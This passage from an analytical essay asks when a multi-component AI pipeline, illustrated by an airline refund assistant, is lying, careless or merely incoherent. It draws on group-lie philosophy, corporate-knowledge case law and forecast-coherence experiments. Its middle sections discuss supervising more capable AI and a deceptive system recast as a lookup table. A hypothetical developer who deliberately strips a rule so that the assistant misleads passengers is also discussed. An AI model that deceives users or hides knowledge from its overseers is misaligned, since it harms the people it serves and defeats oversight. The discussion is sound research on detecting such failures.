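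Hormio adds two conditions that a highly organised group must meet for a statement within its expertise to be honest. The first, "narrative coherence", requires that the statement not conflict with the group's earlier statements, its knowledge, or the beliefs of the subgroups responsible for the matter, unless the group has a coherent reason for the change, such as new evidence. The second, "narrative intention", requires the group to form its position in good faith from the best available evidence. A company that hires only consultants who will tell it what it wants to hear fails this second condition.

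Hormio holds that group knowledge doesn't have to be in any current member's head. It can be in files, as long as the members responsible can reach them and the files are connected to the right roles and lines of communication. The airline's policy page meets these conditions.

One of Hormio's examples is the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 2019 its head said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had written otherwise for years and no new evidence supported the change. Hormio calls this a group lie whatever the head personally believed. A sincere speaker can therefore voice a group's lie, which the speaker standard doesn't allow for.

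There is a risk of counting every mix-up as a lie. Hormio separates lies from honest mistakes by how far the statement departs from what the group knew and how often the group repeats it. Hormio also says that a spokesperson's statement is a lie when it *knowingly* sets aside the group's knowledge, and allows that some spokespersons are merely inept. Yet in the agency example, Hormio finds the intention to deceive in the incoherence itself, whatever any individual intended. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an organisation can contradict its own files without anyone knowing.

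Repetition is also a poor guide for software. The refund assistant could give the same wrong answer to a thousand passengers in an afternoon before any employee noticed. It would be fairer to start counting repetitions when someone who can correct the error learns of it.

On this approach, the lost page and the cut condition are honest mistakes at first. They become lies if the airline learns about them and lets the assistant keep giving the same answer. The contradicted page is a lie by Hormio's test, because the answerer had the airline's rule and set it aside. The result is less certain under Lackey's definition. If the airline wanted accurate answers, only the answerer could have intended to deceive. It would then resemble a bad press officer, and the airline should retract what it said.

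The designed omission meets all three of Lackey's conditions. The airline believes that late claims are impossible, states the opposite through its assistant, and arranged this to mislead passengers. This assumes that the developer acted with the airline's authority. If the developer acted alone, the lie would be harder to attribute to the airline. The case otherwise resembles Hyska's example of an executive who deliberately keeps a spokesperson uninformed.

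### Adding up what everyone knows

Courts face a similar problem when a company makes a false statement and no single employee knew enough to recognise that it was false. American securities law uses the term "scienter" for the intent that separates fraud from a negligent or accidental misstatement (Erickson 2024, *Structural Scienter*). A company has no mind of its own, so a court needs a theory of what it means for a company to have this intent.

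One theory is the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Its best-known statement is in the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank didn't report any of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

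The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee put the information together.

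The jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either because an employee did or because the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The jury heard evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Internal memos and a branch manual also covered transactions of this kind. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

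In *United States v. SAIC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected the doctrine for a different law, the False Claims Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. SAIC was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials and had promised that it had no conflicts of interest, but it had ties to companies with a stake in the subject. The trial judge had told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information".

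The D.C. Circuit thought this could turn a communication failure into fraud. The jury could have found SAIC liable even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting relationships, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court quoted an earlier judgment's warning about "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". It set aside the False Claims Act verdict but upheld the finding that SAIC had breached its contract, since a company can breach a contract without committing fraud.

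The D.C. Circuit agreed with the First Circuit that companies shouldn't be able to escape liability by dividing up what they know, but thought the False Claims Act already dealt with this. The act's definition of "knowingly" covers "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" as well as actual knowledge. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff may use that structure as evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, but must show more than ordinary negligence.

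Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the doctrine. *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* distinguishes a toothless version from a "worryingly permissive" one. It describes the toothless version as mere aggregation, so that if one employee knows A, another knows B and a third knows C, the company knows all three. To find that a company knew something none of its employees knew, a court must also credit it with what those facts imply together.

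In the original refund assistant, the rewriter received the user's plan to fly before applying, and the answerer received the rule that passengers must apply before travelling. Simple aggregation credits the assistant with both facts, but to say it knew that the plan would fail, we have to combine them on its behalf. That is easy here, but an airline's index might hold thousands of pages, and people can't be expected to have drawn every conclusion that follows from them. If a standard credited the airline with all of those conclusions, almost any avoidable error would look like a knowing falsehood.

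In all four variants, airline staff wrote the policy page, so the airline knew the rule whether or not the page reached the answerer. With pooling, all four replies contradict what the airline knew. That alone doesn't make the lost page or the cut condition fraudulent, because even the First Circuit's approach also required wilfulness. Pooling isn't needed to judge the designed omission, because the developer knew the rule and arranged for the answerer not to see it. Neither court was considering software, but the D.C. Circuit's distinction between a breakdown in communication and deliberate ignorance applies naturally to a pipeline.

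*Structural Scienter* proposes locating a company's fraudulent intent in its design. Courts usually start with the intentions of individual employees and attribute them to the company. For a pipeline, the proposal would mean examining the summariser's instructions, who wrote them and what they were for, before asking what any model believed.

### Answers as well informed as any part of the system

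The most demanding standard is ascription universality, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed while trying to find out whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) describes it as a formal version of transparency or honesty. A system meets it if, as far as we can tell, the system's stated beliefs contain as much information as any other set of beliefs we could ascribe to it. If the refund assistant met this standard, its answers would include any useful information about late claims held anywhere in the pipeline.

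Christiano's own definition has several steps. It compares a system A that answers questions with a computation C, which can be any process a computer could run.

We first find out what A believes by asking it. If A answers that a claim is probably true, we take that as its belief. Christiano accepts that this wouldn't work for a system that answered dishonestly, but the aim is to find a system whose answers we can rely on.

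Next we ascribe beliefs to C in every reasonable way. We can look at its answers, if it gives any. We can treat it as pursuing a goal and work out what it must believe, as when we infer from a chess program's moves that it expects Black to win. We can also look at how its behaviour depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number hadn't been prime, we can say that it knows the number is prime. We can do the same for any part of C. Christiano wants A to be better informed than C whichever method we use, and doesn't claim that any one method finds what C really believes.

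We then need a way to say that one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too strict to require better estimates on every question, because even learning a true fact can move some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead judges both sets of beliefs from a third point of view, such as our own. Let 𝔼₁ and 𝔼₂ be the expectations given by the two sets of beliefs, and let 𝔼 be ours. Then 𝔼₁ dominates 𝔼₂ if

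𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

for every quantity X that stays within fixed limits and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever we learn about what the two sides think, we still expect X to be what the first side expects.

For example, let X be 1 if the airline pays a claim made after the trip and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the assistant's answer puts the expected value of X at 0.9, while the policy page supports a value of 0.02. If we learned both figures, we would adopt the page's figure. The assistant would dominate only if we adopted 0.9, so it does not dominate.

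Finally, A "epistemically dominates" C if A's stated beliefs dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. No fixed system could do this for every computation, since there is always a computation more sophisticated than the system. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems, A[C], which receive more resources as C becomes more complex and may also examine C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C.

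Hubinger words the standard slightly differently, comparing a system's answers with beliefs ascribed to that same system. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, and said that Geoffrey Irving, then a colleague at OpenAI, was calling a similar property "belief closure". Hubinger's version is more natural for a pipeline, where the worry is that one component has information that never reaches the user.

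#### Objections and replies

Whether a system counts as universal depends on who is judging, because the system must know any fact the judge knows. A system might therefore qualify when its engineers judge it but not when its users do. Christiano accepted this and replied that we may have to settle for conclusions such as that Google's engineers believe their system serves its users reasonably well. This is a weakness in the case of the refund assistant, because an engineer who had never read the airline's fare rules might have no reason to trust the policy page over the answer.

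A commenter asked why we should be reassured by a judgment less informed than our own. In reply, Christiano gave the example of an AI that would seem safe to someone who knew little chemistry. It might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but overall we should expect it to be safe. Christiano also saw the problem as a sign that the definition needed improving.

A related objection is that the definition requires only that we *believe* A is better informed, not that it is. Christiano thought the stronger requirement was unachievable. We worry about AI safety because we have reasons to expect something to go wrong, and a system that removed those reasons would have addressed our worry, even if something could still go wrong.

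It is also unclear which ascriptions are reasonable. Christiano called this the most informal part of the definition and offered only a rule of thumb, that the method of ascription shouldn't do the hard work itself. This helps with the lost page, because the original assistant gives the right deadline to a user who asks for it, so ascribing that information to the system takes very little work. It would take far more work to combine forty pages of fare rules into a conclusion that nobody at the airline had ever drawn.

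Another commenter doubted that we can work out a system's beliefs from its behaviour at all, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and irrational habits, and we would have to choose among them. Christiano's method avoids part of this problem by considering many ascriptions of belief without choosing between them, but someone still has to decide which ones to consider.

Hubinger raised a problem that bears on the designed omission. If a deceptive AI system were replaced with a huge table listing the output it would have given to every input, the table would give the same deceptive answers, but it would contain no reasoning to which we could ascribe a contrary belief. The table would therefore look honest if we examined only what happens inside it. Hubinger concluded that we should also count the beliefs of whatever helped to create the system, and warned that this could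 make a practical guarantee much harder to obtain. Christiano replied that the table on its own is easy to dominate, and that we should apply the test to the process that produced it.

Suppose the developer of the refund assistant had deleted the condition from the policy page before launch. No component would contain the real rule, so an inspection of the running pipeline would find nothing missing from its answers. If the inspection also covered the process that built the assistant, as Hubinger and Christiano both recommend in different ways, it would include the developer, who knew the rule.

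It is also uncertain whether anyone can build a universal system. One of Christiano's candidates was a debate between AI systems with a human judge, but he thought none of the practical candidates would plausibly work without further ideas. The hardest case was a program that makes good predictions by a method nobody can explain. A supervisor could learn from the program's record that its predictions were reliable and still be unable to interpret the information inside the program.

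A small pipeline is easier to check in one respect, because its components pass readable text to one another and we can compare that text with the final answer. But the models in the pipeline may still contain information that nobody knows how to extract.

### Lying, carelessness and innocent error

| Variant | Speaker standard | Group standard | Pooled knowledge | Ascription universality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
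| Lost page | No honesty bug | Honest mistake, until the airline learns of it | Airline knew the rule, but not wilful | Fails, if the index counts as part of the system |
| Cut condition | No honesty bug | Honest mistake, until the airline learns of it | Airline knew the rule, but not wilful | Fails |
| Contradicted page | Honesty bug | Lie for Hormio; for Lackey, it depends whose intention counts | Airline knew the rule; wilful only if the answerer's choice counts as the airline's | Fails |
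| Designed omission | No honesty bug | Lie | Airline knew the rule, and wilful | Fails |

The speaker standard doesn't count the designed omission as dishonest, though it is the worst of the four cases for the passenger. Under ascription universality, the system fails in all four cases, so this standard can't distinguish a lie from an accident. A system can be honest and still fail to use something it has stored, so universality is better understood as a condition that would rule out hidden knowledge, whatever the cause, than as a definition of honesty.

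A false answer is a lie only if someone or something judged it to be false and still gave it or arranged for it to be given. In the contradicted page case this is the answerer, and in the designed omission case it is the developer. In the second case the airline is lying even though no component says anything it disbelieves, so it is dangerous to infer that a whole system is honest because its parts are sincere.

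An error is careless if someone could have prevented it by taking reasonable precautions, even if nobody judged the answer false. If the airline never checked whether its summariser keeps conditions and deadlines, the cut condition is careless, since a fare rule is of little use without them. If the developer removed conditions only to make the replies shorter, without thinking about the consequences, the designed omission would be careless too. If staff had read complaints about the missing conditions and ignored them, that would be closer to the "reckless disregard" the D.C. Circuit described.

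The lost page could be an innocent error. Suppose the airline had tested its retriever on hundreds of questions about bereavement fares, the retriever missed the page because this passenger worded the question unusually, and the airline corrected the answer as soon as it found out. The reply would still be false, and the passenger might still deserve compensation, but nobody would have lied or been careless.

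The answer and the policy page are the same in all four variants, so an investigator would need other evidence to tell the variants apart. The text passed at each handoff would show where the rule disappeared. The answerer's reasoning might show whether it noticed a contradiction. The summariser's instructions, and the developer's reasons for writing them, would show whether anyone wanted the rule to disappear.

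## How coherent parts can make an incoherent whole

Coherent components can make up an incoherent system, just as sincere components can make up a dishonest one. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies how this happens in systems whose components state probabilities. In the simplest example, a research component gives a Republican a 0.6 chance of winning an election, and a forecasting component gives a Democrat a 0.6 chance. The coupling constraint here is that exactly one of the two parties wins, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. We can only find the error by applying this constraint to both probabilities together, since 0.6 is a possible probability for either event alone.

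### Bets that cannot lose

A bettor could exploit these two probabilities if the system treated each as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 when that party wins. The bettor sells the system one ticket on each party for $0.60 each. The system pays $1.20 and collects $1 whichever party wins, so it always loses $0.20. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a "Dutch book". If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

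The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turn this theorem into a test for language models. They compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar of tickets traded. For the election it is $0.10, which the bettor gets by selling two tickets that pay $0.50 each. You can run the test without knowing who won.

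We can also measure incoherence as a distance. If we plot the two probabilities as the point (0.6, 0.6), the coherent pairs lie on the line where the coordinates add up to 1. The nearest is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. Kotawala uses this straight-line distance. Andrews and Sarkar's guaranteed profit is also a distance. It equals the largest change to any one probability when we make the probabilities coherent in the way that keeps that largest change as small as possible. Here each probability has to move by 0.10. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) credits De Bona and Finger with showing in 2015 that measures based on distance and on Dutch books coincide.

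The incoherence matters even if nobody places these bets, because anyone who plans around both numbers is relying on probabilities that add up to 120%. But a forecast that is safe from Dutch books can still be wrong.

A single model can be incoherent when it answers related questions separately. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in its own session. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, when the sum should have been 0.7833. The average profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities ran from about $0.002 per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about $0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. In a separate experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, this profit rose when some of the questions concerned two stocks jointly.

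Components often have different jobs, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) questions whether we should expect coherence across roles. It suggests giving a model one role, such as weather forecaster, and testing its coherence within that role. Testing each role separately seems reasonable when nobody combines the components' numbers, but less so when a system presents them to a user as a single forecast.

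### Four specialists and 250%

In one of Kotawala's tests, four models estimated which sector would produce the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or everything else. Each model saw only one option and estimated its probability. The four answers were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50 instead of 1.

The excess over 1 is 1.50, and the distance to the nearest coherent forecast is 1.50/√4, or 0.75. To reach that forecast, we subtract a quarter of the excess, 0.375, from each number and get 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335.

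Kotawala describes the original estimates as well calibrated for the questions the models received. A forecaster is calibrated if its 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, so we can't judge calibration from one question. But three of the four options can't each have a chance of about 70%. It is safer to say only that each estimate was coherent by itself.

The correction cuts the lowest estimate from 39% to 1.5%. Dividing every estimate by 2.50 would also make them add up to 1, but would leave that option at 15.6%. Both results are coherent. Kotawala's method gives the first because it is closer to the original estimates in straight-line distance, which doesn't by itself make it the better forecast.

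### When coherent parts are enough

To say exactly when this can happen, Kotawala starts with a set of *m* yes-or-no questions and the logical relations between them. A forecast is a list of *m* probabilities, or a point in *m*-dimensional space. The coherent set, M\*, contains every point that some probability distribution over the possible combinations of answers could produce. For the election, M\* is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Other relations give other shapes. For example, the probability of "A and B" can't exceed the probability of A or that of B, and can't be less than their sum minus 1.

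Kotawala's systems use "owner-selected" aggregation, in which each question belongs to one component and the system copies that component's number. Before any copying, Kotawala corrects each component separately by moving its numbers to the nearest list that obeys the constraints on its own questions. If *x* is the combined list and Π\*(*x*) is the point in M\* nearest to it, the compositional residual is the distance between them:

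ε\* = ‖*x* − Π\*(*x*)‖

Since each component's own numbers are already coherent, any remaining distance comes from combining them.

The theorem compares M\* with M⊠, the set of points that satisfy each component's own constraints, whether or not they satisfy the coupling constraints. Under owner selection, coherent parts always produce a coherent whole if and only if M\* = M⊠, meaning that the coupling constraints rule out nothing that the components' own constraints allow.

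The proof has two short parts:

- Suppose the two sets are the same. Any combination of coherent parts is in M⊠, so it is also in M\*, and the residual is zero.
- Suppose M\* is smaller. Pick a point that is in M⊠ but not in M\*, and have each component state its own portion of that point. Every portion is coherent, but the system reassembles the original point, which is not.

In the election, each component answers one question and may give any number from 0 to 1, so M⊠ is a square. M\* is only one diagonal of that square. At every other point, including (0.6, 0.6), coherent components produce an incoherent forecast.

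The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Two components could happen to answer 0.6 and 0.4. Kotawala acknowledges that the mathematics is classical. The practical contribution is a check that a running system can perform on its own outputs before the forecast outcomes are known.

### Averaging complete forecasts

Averaging the components' answers avoids the problem if every component answers every question coherently. Suppose one component gives the Republican 0.6 and the Democrat 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1. With owner selection, the system could instead take the Republican number from the first component and the Democrat number from the second, which gives 0.6 and 0.6 again.

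Averaging works because the coherent set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An average of coherent forecasts is therefore always coherent, however much the forecasters disagree. (Majority votes on yes-or-no claims offer no such guarantee.)

The drawback of averaging is that it requires 16 estimates for four models and four outcomes, while owner selection requires four. Averaging also makes every specialist answer questions outside its specialty, which designers use specialists to avoid.

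Averaging several answers to each question separately is less effective, because the answers to different questions may still conflict. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 ten times on each question and averaged the results. This reduced by 42% the violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to 1.

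### How often the parts conflict

Kotawala measured the residual on 469 sets of questions with four kinds of logical relation:

- negation, where one question is the opposite of the other;
- conjunction, with questions about A, B, and "A and B";
- disjunction, with questions about A, B, and "A or B";
- partition, with a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen.

The first three kinds came from a dataset that Paleka and colleagues built to test forecasters' consistency, and the partitions came from Polymarket, a prediction market. The four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B, each gave eight estimates per question. Kotawala averaged these and made each model's forecast coherent across the whole set, then randomly assigned each question to one of the models. Four random assignments for each set produced 1,876 combined forecasts.

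The combined forecast was incoherent in 94% of partitions, 66% of negations, 43% of disjunctions and 33% of conjunctions. This order makes sense because the probabilities in a partition must add up to exactly 1, while the probability of "A and B" only has to fall within a range. The average residual was 0.118 for partitions and 0.058 for conjunctions.

These percentages count any residual above zero, however small. In the 1,770 cases that Kotawala could score against known outcomes, half of the residuals were 0.004 or less, and a quarter were above 0.154. Serious incoherence was common, but much less common than the 94% figure suggests.

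The size of the residual depends on how much the models disagree. For partitions, Kotawala's formula gives the average squared residual as roughly the variance of the models' estimates for each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. The two forecasters above have estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 for each party, with a variance of 0.01. If we assign the two questions at random, the squared residual is 0 for half of the assignments and 0.02 for the other half, so the average is also 0.01. In the experiment, the observed values were within 7% of the prediction for every relation except conjunction, where they were 17% lower. A developer could therefore use a small trial to estimate how large the residual will be before deciding which component gets which question.

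Coherence also depends on which questions go to the same model. A fixed routing scheme gave all the outcomes in a partition to one model, and only 36% of partition forecasts were incoherent. The same scheme split negation pairs between two models that disagreed strongly, and 98.5% of those forecasts were incoherent.

### One model, a planner and a shared constraint

Replacing the four models with four runs of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced the average residual to between 22% and 60% of its size with different models, depending on the relation. Kotawala also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. The residual shrank for partitions but grew for the other relations, and Kotawala concludes that sampling noise isn't the cause. This seems too strong, because mixing identical coherent forecasts can't create incoherence, so the runs must still have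 differed from one another. A test with three different models supports the conclusion better, because raising the number of estimates per question from 8 to 32 barely changed the residual.

A real system would not choose its specialists at random, so Kotawala also had Claude Haiku 4.5 act as a planner. For each of 20 partitions, the planner chose a model for every outcome and wrote some context for that model. The average residual was 0.113, compared with 0.231 for the same partitions under random assignment, but all 20 forecasts were still incoherent.

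Kotawala argues that the forecasts are incoherent because the specialists have no access to the coupling constraint. To test this, Kotawala kept the planner's choices for the 20 partitions and collected each specialist's estimate under two conditions. In the "blind" condition, a specialist received only its own outcome. In the "informed" condition, it also received the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other specialists' blind estimates. The average residual fell from 0.519 in the blind condition to 0.298 in the informed condition. Sixteen partitions improved and three got worse, but every informed forecast was still incoherent.

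The result supports the explanation, with some reservations. The informed specialists received both the rule and one another's estimates, so we can't tell which helped. The blind residual was also more than twice as large as under random assignment of the same partitions, and Kotawala can't fully account for the difference. The improvement may have been only partial because each specialist saw the others' old estimates but not their revised ones. If four specialists learn that their numbers add up to 2.50, each still has to guess how much the others will cut.

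With stronger models, the incoherence was smaller but no less frequent. Kotawala repeated the partition experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The share of incoherent forecasts was 97.8%, slightly above the earlier 94%, while the average residual fell from 0.118 to 0.072. About a quarter of the residuals were still above 0.10. The theorem also applies to the models released since then, because it doesn't depend on how good the components are.

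### Four repairs

Kotawala compared four ways to repair partition forecasts. Three used language models, and the fourth used geometric projection, which moves the combined forecast to the nearest coherent one.

| Repair | Partitions tested | Average residual | Still above 0.05 | Made worse | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search for each specialist | 30 | 0.260 → 0.283 | 87% | 20 | One search per specialist |
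| Telling specialists about the other outcomes | 30 | 0.260 → 0.066 | 53% | 5 | None |
| A model that combines the estimates | 100 | 0.214 → 0.028 | 15% | 7 | One model call |
| Geometric projection | 100 | 0.214 → 0 | 0% | 0 | About a millisecond |

Giving each specialist more evidence made the problem slightly worse. In one partition, three specialists each estimated the probability that the world's population in mid-2027 would fall in a different range. All three searched and found recent United Nations estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion, and each then gave its range a probability of about 70%, which raised their total to 2.22. Searching might have improved the estimates of a specialist that considered all three ranges together.

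In a separate comparison on 100 partitions, listing the alternatives in each specialist's prompt reduced the average residual from 0.235 to 0.090. Adding an instruction that the probabilities must add up to 1 reduced it only to 0.081, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Models can solve the problem with more computation. In the same comparison, Kotawala gave a planner tools to question specialists repeatedly and then submit a final forecast. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, the average residual fell below 0.01. With GPT-5.5, the residual was zero on every partition, but this took between six and seven times as many specialist calls as asking about each outcome once.

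Projection needs no additional calls. For a partition, it usually subtracts an equal share of the excess from each number, as in the startup example. If that would make a number negative, it sets that number to zero and divides the remaining excess among the others. For conjunctions and disjunctions, where several constraints can apply at once, it can correct for each in turn, repeating until the numbers settle at the nearest coherent point.

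But the comparison gives projection an advantage. Kotawala notes that projection receives the constraints in exact form, while the language models have to work from ordinary text. The residual also measures the same distance that projection removes, so projection is guaranteed to score zero whether or not the forecast improved. Neither election component gave the repaired estimate of 0.5, and whether that number is anyone's belief is a separate question.

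### Whether the repaired forecasts are more accurate

There is a mathematical reason to expect some improvement. If the true probabilities, *p*\*, satisfy the constraints, then

‖Π\*(*x*) − *p*\*‖² ≤ ‖*x* − *p*\*‖² − (ε\*)²

Projection reduces the total squared error by at least the square of the residual. This is because M\* is convex, and moving from outside a convex set to its nearest point brings us closer to every point in the set.

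Suppose the airline adds two components to the refund assistant. One estimates a 0.1 chance that the finance department will pay a late claim, and the other a 0.6 chance that it will refuse. Projection adds 0.15 to each, giving 0.25 and 0.75. If the department refuses every late claim, the total squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.125. But the guarantee covers the forecast as a whole, and a passenger who sees only the chance of payment would get a less accurate estimate than before the repair.

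The guarantee also fails if the assumed logic is wrong. Suppose the finance department sometimes offers a voucher instead of paying or refusing, and the true chances are 0.1 for payment, 0.6 for refusal and 0.3 for a voucher. Then the two original estimates were correct, and projection would make them wrong to satisfy a constraint that doesn't hold.

Kotawala scored the forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Projecting the combined forecasts lowered the score by 0.0137 for negation, 0.0076 for conjunction and 0.0048 for partitions. It raised the score by 0.0027 for disjunction, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Kotawala attributes the increase to some recorded outcomes for "A or B" that didn't follow from the recorded outcomes for A and B. If so, the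 assumed logic was wrong in those cases.

To test whether the improvement matters for decisions, Kotawala simulated a bettor who divides a stake among the possible answers in proportion to the system's probabilities. In 1,252 cases with a single correct answer, projection raised the logarithm of the payoff by an average of 0.168, or about 18% more money per bet. The average over all 1,770 scored cases was 0.115. For two other kinds of bettor, who correct incoherent probabilities before using them, the gain was 0.006, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The harm therefore depends on whether the person or system using the probabilities corrects them first.

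Even the first bettor's gain needs careful interpretation, because dividing a stake in proportion to the probabilities already makes the shares add up to 1. For partitions, the experiment therefore mostly compares two corrections, scaling the probabilities down and subtracting from them. Subtracting did better on average. But in the startup example, it would leave only 1.5% of the stake on the lowest option, compared with 15.6% after scaling. Such a small stake would be costly if that option won.

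Projection also ignores why each component gave its number. In the refund example, one component might have read the policy page while the other was guessing, yet both estimates move by the same amount. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to read the forecaster's reasoning as well as its probabilities. For each forecasting question, another model wrote related questions, such as its opposite or a list of alternative outcomes. The GPT-5.1 forecaster answered them all, and the small model revised the answers together. Its training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and discouraged large changes to the original forecasts.

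Yuan and colleagues' model improved the Brier score by 9.3% on a benchmark of real forecasting questions and reduced each kind of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Projection removed all the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. An untrained language model that reconciled the forecasts also made them fully consistent, but worsened the score by 4.0%. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning behind each estimate from their model, its improvement fell to 2.7%, so most of the additional accuracy seems to come from that reasoning. However, the forecaster must answer several related questions for each one that a user asks.

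### Monitoring a running system

A developer can have the system record the residual and show large values to an operator, replace each incoherent forecast with the projected one, or refuse to act when the residual is above some threshold.

To find useful thresholds, Kotawala defined the harmful cases as the quarter in which the proportional bettor lost the most from incoherence. A threshold of about 0.15 flagged 25% of all cases and caught 91% of the harmful ones. Raising it to about 0.22 flagged 14% and caught 51%. The lower threshold makes sense if flagged cases are corrected by projection, which takes almost no computation, and the higher one makes sense if a person has to review each flagged case. A developer whose users correct for incoherence themselves would need different thresholds, because fewer cases would be harmful.

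A single large residual could also be bad luck, since a component's estimate varies from sample to sample. Kotawala therefore proposes a test that accumulates evidence over time. After *t* forecasts, its value is

E_t = ∏ exp[λ(ε_s² − m_s/4K_s) − λ²m_s/2K_s]

where the product runs over the forecasts *s* = 1 to *t*. For each forecast, ε_s is the residual, m_s is the number of questions and K_s is the number of samples per question, while λ is a positive number that sets the test's sensitivity. The term m_s/4K_s is an upper limit on the average squared residual that sampling noise alone can produce. Residuals have to exceed this allowance repeatedly for E_t to grow large. The operator chooses an acceptable probability of a false alarm, α, and raises an alarm when E_t reaches 1/α. If the system's underlying probabilities are coherent, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α, however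 long the test runs.

Kotawala tried the test on the four original models' separate answers, with α set to 1 in 10,000. It raised an alarm for Llama after 16 question sets, for GPT-5.4-nano after 177 and for GPT-5.4-mini after 422. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all 603 sets without an alarm.

The absence of an alarm from this test is weak evidence of coherence, because the test makes a large allowance for noise. For two questions with eight samples each, the allowance is 2/32, or 0.0625. The election forecast of 0.6 and 0.6 has a squared residual of only 0.02, so a system could repeat it forever without triggering an alarm. With 32 samples per question, the allowance would fall to about 0.016, and the test could eventually detect the incoherence.

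### Who supplies the constraints

Most of Kotawala's evidence comes from simulated routing. The tests closest to a working product are the 20 partitions with a planner and the comparison of routing methods on 100 partitions, but even there Kotawala wrote the questions and knew how they were related. The measured rates therefore show what can happen when models answer linked questions separately, but not how often deployed products do this.

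The greater practical obstacle is that someone must state the coupling constraints before a system can compute the residual. This is feasible when components fill in labelled fields, such as "probability of payment" and "probability of refusal", because a developer can specify the relations between the fields once. It is much harder when components exchange free text. Kotawala suggests using a classifier to detect logical relations between pairs of questions, or requiring planners to declare them, but leaves the general problem unsolved.

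The original refund assistant is one of the hard cases. Neither the answerer's "yes" nor the suggester's follow-up question stated a probability, and nobody had told the system that both bear on whether the airline accepts late claims. To measure a residual, a person or another model would first have to recognise that connection and turn each sentence into an estimate of the probability that the airline accepts such claims.

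## Votes and discussions among several models

Majority votes on yes-or-no claims can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent, whereas an average of coherent forecasts stays coherent. Suppose the airline replaces the refund assistant's answerer with three models that vote on each point. A passenger whose flight is delayed applies for the bereavement fare at the airport, after the scheduled departure time but before takeoff. The policy page says only that passengers must apply before they travel.

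Model A thinks the passenger applied in time and that the airline will therefore pay. Model B agrees about the timing but believes the airline never pays claims on discounted tickets like this one. Model C believes the airline pays claims that arrive in time, but it counts from the scheduled departure and so thinks the passenger applied too late.

| | The passenger applied in time | If the passenger applied in time, the airline will pay | The airline will pay |
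|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

When several models vote on related questions, the majority can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even if each model's own answers are consistent. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, credit legal scholars with noticing it in courts. For example, two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and a different pair may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract. Only one judge then accepts both findings, so the majority votes against liability.

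Any two of the majority's three positions are compatible, so software that compared the assistant's claims two at a time would miss the contradiction. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that majority voting can produce such a contradiction only when the claims include a set of three or more that conflict together but not in any smaller combination.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve the problem

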